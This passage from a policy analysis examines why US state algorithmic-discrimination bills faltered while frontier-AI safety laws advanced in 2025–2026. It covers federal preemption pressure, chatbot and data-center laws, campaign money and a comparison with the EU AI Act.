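Other classifications differ even more. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later* counts 113 consumer-protection bills in 2025, including measures on fraud. Gluck and colleagues put 11% of their 210 bills in a group for high-risk AI and automated decisions, and about 8% in two groups for AI safety and frontier models. Nineteen of the high-risk bills never got past introduction.

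The way trackers label bills also makes frontier-safety bills look more successful by comparison. If a discrimination bill loses its duty of care and impact assessments and then passes, as in Texas, trackers count it in another category. SB 53 is far weaker than SB 1047, but it still counts as a frontier-safety law because trackers define that category by the models and dangers a bill covers. A fairer comparison would measure how much of each bill survived, and by that measure both kinds did badly.

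Brennen reports a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in 2026 and a slow advance of frontier-safety laws in Democratic states. Illinois was the only state to add a full frontier-safety law that year. Some legislators still proposed broad discrimination protections. A Hawaii bill described by the Free State Foundation (2026) would have required deployers to run risk programs against algorithmic discrimination and test their systems before and after release. New York's Senate passed a bill requiring independent audits of high-risk systems and sent it to the Assembly in June, according to Engine.

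Bill counts cannot establish that one fight caused another bill to fail, and they omit bills that legislators decided not to write. The best hint of a wider reluctance to regulate AI comes from mid-2025, when MultiState reported that even narrow bills on AI in insurance, renting and employment were struggling to reach governors. A month earlier, it had written that Connecticut's retreat showed momentum turning against AI regulation nationwide. But any such reluctance was brief. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that June, and by late November states had enacted 15 laws with narrow duties for companies that use AI.

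### White House pressure on Republican states

Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, told a committee on March 24, 2026, that his bill on frontier models and companion chatbots was dear to his heart because it protected children. Two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to White House intervention, and reports that frontier-model bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or changed under federal pressure. In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in broadband money.

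None of the four states with frontier bills had an algorithmic-discrimination law. The White House objected to the frontier rules themselves but not to child-safety rules for chatbots, which President Trump had promised to leave alone in his December order. This pressure probably hurt frontier-safety bills more than anything legislators had heard about Colorado.

Colorado's law may still have contributed indirectly, since the order used it as its example of a bad state law. The Institute for Family Studies says the administration has defended its policy by warning of "woke" state laws such as Colorado's act and the RAISE Act. The administration seems to have extended its complaint about Colorado's law to the RAISE Act, because "woke" is an intelligible label for a law about race and sex discrimination but makes no sense for one about weapons and cyberattacks. But the administration also had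 other reasons to oppose frontier rules, including competition with China, and it would probably have lobbied against Yager's bill even if Colorado had never passed its law.

In Virginia, the federal threat and spillover are competing explanations for legislators' caution. After Youngkin vetoed their last bill, they could have tried again in 2026 under a Democratic governor. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the threat to broadband money led them to hold back on AI. They did pass a law ordering a study of independent organizations that would check AI systems against best practices, according to Engine. Youngkin's veto may also have made them cautious, but the money was the more immediate worry.

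Brennen tested whether the threat to broadband funds explains which states acted, and found no simple pattern. The result depends on whether California is counted among the states with new AI laws. If it isn't, states with new laws had been allotted an average of $742 million in broadband funds by July 1, and the others $921 million, which would suggest that the states with the most to lose held back. If it is, the averages are $874 million for states with new laws and $780 million for the others. Party control mattered little for AI laws overall, with new laws in 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control. It matters much more for full frontier-safety laws, since all three states that have them have Democratic governors and legislatures.

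The administration's view of frontier risk also changed during 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, prompted the White House in April to consider reviewing the most capable systems before release. The order the White House issued in June made these reviews voluntary. News about what models can do changed federal policy on frontier AI within weeks, and the change was unrelated to hiring software.

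### What states could learn from Colorado

Political scientists have long studied how states copy one another's policies, and some, including Craig Volden in a 2016 study of policy abandonment, have studied how states respond when policies fail. It is hard to say what failed in Colorado, because its 2024 law never applied. Other states could learn only the political lesson that a governor who signed such a law would spend the next two years under pressure to undo it.

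Legislators have acted roughly as they would if they had learned that lesson, avoiding the parts of the law that caused the trouble while continuing to regulate AI in other ways. Gluck and colleagues found that few of the laws enacted in 2025 to govern particular uses of AI required impact assessments or risk policies, while eight laws and regulations required companies to tell people about the AI. They add that Colorado's definitions remained "quietly influential" even as states rejected its duties. In 2026 states passed at least six laws on how health insurers use AI, by Brennen's count, including in Republican Iowa. Colorado's old law also covered decisions about insurance coverage, but a rule for one industry provokes less opposition.

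Chatbot laws are the best evidence that legislators did not turn against AI regulation in general. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, most of them based on laws that California and New York had passed the year before. Eight came from states under full Republican control. Some are harsher than anything Colorado tried. Engine describes a Tennessee law that makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to do things such as provide emotional support, and lets people sue for $150,000. Colorado's old law did not let individuals sue. Tennessee passed its law in the same session in which Yager gave up his frontier rules, so the state had evidently not become protective of AI developers generally.

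Illinois copied its frontier-safety law from California and New York in the same way. Legislators who learn from other states had a discouraging example of an algorithmic-discrimination law and an encouraging example of a frontier-safety law. A governor could also point to California's SB 53 as proof that the biggest developers would tolerate such rules.

The learning explanation has limits even for discrimination bills. Texas abandoned the Colorado approach in March 2025, before Colorado had delayed its law, and Connecticut dropped its duty of care that May. Both could have been responding to the same lobbying that Colorado faced. New York's senators passed their audit bill even after seeing what had happened in Colorado. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* finds that Democratic leadership, younger voters and money to run new programs help explain which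 states legislated on AI in 2025, and none of these depends on what another state did.

### Voters and the innovation argument

The innovation argument influenced the fights over algorithmic-discrimination bills by persuading governors. Polis, Lamont and Youngkin all used it, and each could stop or discourage a bill by himself. Its influence did not depend on public support, and there is little evidence that it would have persuaded the public.

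PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* reports that public skepticism about AI is rising. Skepticism alone doesn't show that voters would reject the argument that regulation could drive companies away, because someone can distrust AI and still oppose a law that might reduce local jobs. A proper test would randomly split people into two groups, tell one that a bill could drive companies away and the other which harms it could prevent, and compare their support for it.

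Data centers come closer to a test, since they are the most visible form of the investment that AI promises. In Wisconsin, 69% of voters thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*. In the Wisconsin city of Port Washington, 66% voted to require voter approval for data center tax incentives. For 15 years, as Brennen notes, states did little about data centers except give them tax breaks. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 28 laws on data centers, many of which gave the states more control. The Wisconsin voters had heard the promise of jobs and investment and were not impressed, though their main worries may have been electricity and water, which hiring software and safety frameworks do not affect.

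PYMNTS reports that technology lobbyists are giving up on preventing state AI laws and asking for consistent ones instead. OpenAI calls its version of this approach "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a common standard that becomes national in practice. The call for consistency is a much weaker objection to frontier-safety laws than to a law like Colorado's, because the frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois already share most of their text.

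The older argument persists. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), published on December 1, 2026, presents a technology trade group's warning that broad and inconsistent state laws create "barriers to innovation". The announcement discusses chatbot rules, digital replicas and Illinois's audits of frontier developers together, and does not mention Colorado. Engine tries to connect frontier-safety laws to small business by arguing that they affect startups that build products on the largest models. The laws put no duties on those startups. A developer could pass the cost of an audit on to them, but an audit is a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

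### Money in the 2026 campaigns

Politicians who see a colleague lose office for regulating AI may avoid the subject, whatever voters think of AI. The industry had enough money to try to defeat candidates who favor regulation. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by AI investors and executives, raised over $100 million, but by September 2026 it had "failed to defeat pro-regulation candidates", according to MultiState. Industry money also supported some pro-regulation candidates, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado, the sponsor of the frontier whistleblower bill.

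Campaign money can also deter legislators without winning any races, and election results would not show that effect. The votes on Illinois's law, SB 315, suggest that the money did not deter legislators there. The Illinois House passed the bill in May 2026 with no votes against, even though all its seats were up for election that November.

Democrats then gained more than 500 state legislative seats and full control of six more states. MultiState expects this to lead to stronger AI safety laws in California, New Mexico, Oregon, Massachusetts and Maryland. In Texas, where Democrats won the governorship and the state House, legislators filed more than 30 AI bills within weeks, including some on safety oversight and reporting incidents with rogue AI. Voters had many reasons to choose Democrats, so the results don't show what voters thought of AI regulation. Data centers were a clearer issue,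 and nine winning candidates for governor had supported pausing their construction.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU put rules on algorithmic discrimination and other AI rules into one statute, the AI Act. A backlash against one kind of rule could spread to the other more easily there than in the United States, because critics could attack the whole Act at once.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and lending. For such uses, the proposal would have moved the start date from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission did not propose to postpone the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Developers of frontier models would therefore still have to assess and reduce the risks of those models.

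These duties are broader than any in California, New York or Illinois. CSIS points out that the EU uses a lower computing threshold, can add smaller models it considers dangerous, and counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among the risks. If objections to regulating hiring software naturally carried over to frontier models, the EU's rules should have been easy to attack.

The difference resembles the American one, and the number of companies affected is again a plausible reason. High-risk rules apply to employers, banks and schools across the continent, while the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to only a few developers. Practical problems also mattered, because the technical standards companies needed for high-risk systems were late, whereas developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow.
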